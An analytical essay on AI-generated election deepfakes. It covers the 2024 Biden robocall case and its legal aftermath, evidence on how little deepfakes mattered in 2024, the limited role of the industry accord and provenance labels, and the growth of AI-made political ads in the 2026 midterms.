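The government's response relied mostly on older telephone law. On 8 February 2024, the FCC confirmed that a 1991 law's limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices cover AI-generated voices. Callers generally need a person's consent before playing such a message to a home phone. The ruling gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for pursuing AI robocalls, but a consent rule may not do much to deter someone willing to fake the president's voice and caller ID.

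Lingo settled with the FCC in August 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million, half the proposed penalty, and to check its customers and their numbers more carefully. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, applied its usual $1,000 for each and doubled the total because his conduct was serious, including his use of AI to imitate the president. The offence was the false caller ID, so Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired a human impressionist.

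In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted organising the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. His defence was that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. The recording also never gave Biden's name. Kramer's explanation does not fit well with his behaviour at the time, since he kept quiet for weeks, and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails.

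Three voters and the League of Women Voters won a civil case against Kramer, who ignored it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explained that his acquittal did not block their claims, which came under different laws and required a lower standard of proof. Each voter was due $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two state election laws, and the court tripled the sum to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. On 21 November 2025, the judge ordered him to pay and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Voice Broadcasting and Life had already settled and agreed to adopt measures against similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters.

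Insurance Journal reported that Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 he owed the voters or the FCC's fine. No payment appears to have been reported since.

### Did the calls keep anyone at home?

Nobody seems to have measured that directly. The secretary of state had predicted 88,000 Democratic ballots, but voters cast 121,152 (AllSides, *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction*, 2024). Biden won with 77,051 write-in votes, about 64% of the total (Steinhauser, *On the trail*, 2024).

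Those figures rule out a collapse in turnout, but a small effect could easily go unnoticed in them. If one call in twenty had kept a voter at home, the loss would have been about 480 votes, or 0.4% of the ballots cast. The number of people reached is also uncertain, because Kramer told investigators he had targeted 5,000.

All three voters in the civil case realised that the call was fake and voted, but people who go to court over a robocall are unlikely to be typical of those who received it. When the former party chair returned one of the missed calls that Sunday evening, the woman who answered said she had received a call from President Biden and asked to be taken off the list.

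## Did deepfakes matter less than feared, and was the accord the reason?

Deepfakes mattered less in 2024 than many people had feared, as far as anyone could measure. The accord was probably not the main reason. Some of its signatories' safeguards may have helped, but provenance signals are the least likely to have done so.

Věra Jourová of the European Commission called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people voted, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

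### What researchers counted

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political cases from a year of elections.

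That number is surprisingly small, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it began in September 2023.

The most quoted figure comes from Meta. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections. That total presumably includes unrelated claims such as health hoaxes, so AI's share of election misinformation could have been higher. If political claims were a tenth of the total, AI could have produced nearly a tenth of them without the figure reaching 1%.

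Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence more widely. These are some of the counts they gathered:

| Count | Sample | How much was AI |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp study in India | 1,858 viral messages, from a collection of 2 million | About 1% |
| Fact-checks in Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| News Literacy Project, United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
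| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Alan Turing Institute, Britain | Confirmed viral cases in the 2024 general election | 16 cases |
| Alan Turing Institute, EU and France | Confirmed viral cases in the 2024 elections | 11 cases |

Both pairs of researchers had doubted the warnings in advance, so to some extent they were judging their own predictions. But the counts in the table come from several unconnected groups, and none found large numbers of deepfakes.

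In May 2024 the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. Its later study of the American presidential race found volumes of viral AI disinformation that were "far higher" than it had seen elsewhere but still moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Even an analysis published by the Munich Security Conference described AI disinformation campaigns as rarer and less effective than expected (Carr and Köhler, *AI-pocalypse Now*, 2024).

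The fullest account of the American race comes from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In *'Not the AI election'*, Tuquero (2024) found plenty of viral misinformation about vote counting, mail ballots and voting machines, but most of it relied on text posts and old or miscaptioned footage. Purdue University researchers who keep a database of political deepfakes told her that the most common purpose was satire, followed by damaging someone's reputation. The Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

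### What the counts miss

Most of these figures include only fakes that came to the attention of fact-checkers or journalists, who seldom learn of one that stays in a family group chat. The Indian study is valuable because it looked at WhatsApp, but its 1% figure covers only messages that had gone viral.

The counts also tend to miss fakes in small races. A fake recording of a school board candidate might reach a few hundred people, which could be enough to swing the result but too few to interest a national fact-checker. Fakes that nobody recognised as AI are left out too, and they are presumably the most convincing.

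Counting items also reveals little about how many people saw them. The robocall counts as one incident no matter how many voters answered, and Meta's figure could not include it because it came by phone. Some evidence suggests that AI content did not make up for its low volume by reaching more people. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College, who co-wrote a study of political images, told Tuquero that AI-generated images went viral less than traditional memes.

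Simon and Altay agreed that researchers need much better data, but argued that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, even poor data would show traces of it, such as a gap between polls and results. In their view, the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. That seems right for a national election, though it is less reassuring for a local race that nobody polls. Platforms could supply some of the missing data, and the Turing Institute's researchers wanted them to be required to open up data on harmful disinformation campaigns (Stockwell 2025, *Lessons Learned*).

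One kind of harm involves no AI content. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photographed crowd of Kamala Harris supporters was AI-generated. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own pictures. People who believed the claim cited the lack of a reflection of the crowd on the side of Harris's plane, but the plane was angled away from the crowd. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, tried the same defence when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a porn forum.

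Simon and Altay found limited evidence that politicians can benefit from calling something fake, but doubted that blaming AI works much better than ordinary denial. They also cited a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes trusted all types of media less, even after learning that what they had seen was fake.

Provenance might help here, since a press photographer whose camera adds Content Credentials can use them to answer a false claim that a photograph is fake. But most genuine photographs lack these credentials, and a liar can cite their absence as evidence of fakery.

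The Brennan Center accepted that no direct evidence shows AI disinformation changing the outcome of a major election, but argued that looking only at immediately measurable effects ignores a deeper threat to democracy. The argument is logically sound, because voters can lose trust or candidates can suffer abuse without the result changing, and the Turing Institute did find people using AI to stir up hatred against politicians. The Center also said that AI was already eroding "the information ecosystem", citing deepfake robocalls and chatbot misinformation. Those examples show that harmful incidents occurred, but not that voters became worse informed or less trusting overall.

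### Why was 2024 so quiet?

The best-supported explanation is that people who wanted to mislead voters did not need AI. The News Literacy Project found cheapfakes, which are made without AI, seven times as often as AI content in the American election. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. A Russian network used an actor to falsely accuse Harris of a hit-and-run. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each deceptive AI fake in their sample would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

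Price can't be the full explanation, because AI was even cheaper. The audio for the robocall cost a dollar. If only price mattered, more people would have switched to AI.

Limited demand for misinformation may explain why deepfakes mattered less than feared. On this view, people look for stories that fit what they already believe and don't much care how polished those stories are, so extra fakes compete for the same audience. The false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, fits this explanation because AI images of it followed after Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, had spread the story.

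Research on ordinary campaigning also suggests that voters are hard to move. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. None of these experiments tested deepfakes, however, and some fakes can succeed more easily than an ad, because a false message about when or where to vote can keep someone from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate.

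*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes explanations based on cost and quality. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because hidden fakes carried legal and reputational risks. If so, the law and fear of embarrassment restrained people who had the tools to do more harm.

The signatories' strongest claim is that their tools refused many requests for images of politicians. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Vance, Harris, Biden and Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. OpenAI also reported hundreds of thousands of refusals. These safeguards probably prevented some fakes, but nobody knows how many. One person could have tried dozens of times, many users presumably wanted a joke, and anyone determined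 could have used another company's tool. PolitiFact also found that Meta AI readily made images that would have suited the pet-eating story, which didn't require a candidate's face. In any case, a refused request produces no image that could carry a provenance signal.

Meta also took down about 20 covert influence operations in 2024, but Clegg said its investigators look at how such networks behave, whether or not they use AI. The removals therefore owed little to watermarks or metadata. Some of the problem may also have moved to other platforms. Fake videos about the American election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps.

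The case for labels is weaker. Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, told Tuquero that deepfake detection, public awareness and outright bans had all mattered. Sixteen American states had passed laws on AI in elections, and Tuquero listed TikTok's automatic labels among the companies' precautions. Schiff's opinion deserves some weight, but he had no similar election without those precautions to compare with. Labels also apply only after someone has posted a fake, so they cannot easily explain why fact-checkers found so few fakes, unless the prospect of a label put people off making them.

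The timing also doesn't support crediting the accord. Bangladesh voted on 7 January 2024, nearly six weeks before the companies signed, and deepfakes were a tiny share of what its fact-checkers examined. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that warnings of a deepfake wave before the 2020 American election did not come true either. There was no accord then, though the comparison is rough because the tools were much cruder.

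A quiet election is therefore poor evidence that provenance labels worked, since it could also have been quiet because few people tried to deceive voters with AI or because the attempts had not swayed voters. To tell these explanations apart, a platform could have labelled a random half of the harmless AI-made political posts it detected, then compared how many viewers took the labelled and unlabelled posts for real.

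### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability. By the end of 2025 there were signs they were right. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, described people using AI in that year's elections to run financial scams, try to reduce turnout, and spread more sophisticated falsehoods that were harder to debunk. Some political parties were making matters worse.

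In the American midterms of November 2026, AI-made material became a normal part of campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By early September 2026 it had identified at least 164 such ads, backed by $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By 11 October the totals had reached 220 videos and more than $137 million (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at $187 million and reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

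One finding from 2024, that campaigns made little use of AI, no longer holds, at least for American political advertising. But the totals cover any ad made at least partly with AI, even if the AI only replaced stock footage. They are also small by the standards of American politics, since $187 million is a little over 1% of the more than $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 election cycle.

More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice that they contained AI. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute much of the missing disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

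The best-known example came from the Senate race in Texas. The Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue on God and gender. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," Talarico said. Paxton's campaign ran the ad openly, unlike the Russia-linked video about Talarico that surfaced in October.

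The ad might not have counted as deceptive AI election content under the accord. The definition covers convincing fakes, and Paxton's team could have argued that a man with a crayon is plainly a caricature. But a viewer might well recognize the crayon as a joke and still believe that Talarico had said something like the words in the monologue.

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, raised a similar worry before the election, telling Rogelberg that some voters may recognise an ad as AI-made and still absorb its false claims, while others may stop believing anything. This was an expert's expectation rather than a measurement. We can't test it with the spending figures, because campaigns also spend heavily on ordinary ads that seem to change very few votes.

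Provenance signals are most useful when a viewer doesn't know where a video came from, so they help less when a campaign uses a deepfake openly, as Paxton's did. A label could still tell viewers that Talarico never spoke the words, but if Ridout is right, the ad would influence some of them anyway.

Disclosure rules suit this kind of fake better, because a platform that sells an ad knows who bought it. Since January 2024 Meta has required political advertisers to disclose AI-made or altered content in certain cases. Watermarks and metadata could help enforce such a rule by exposing some advertisers who used AI without disclosing it, if the signals survived editing.
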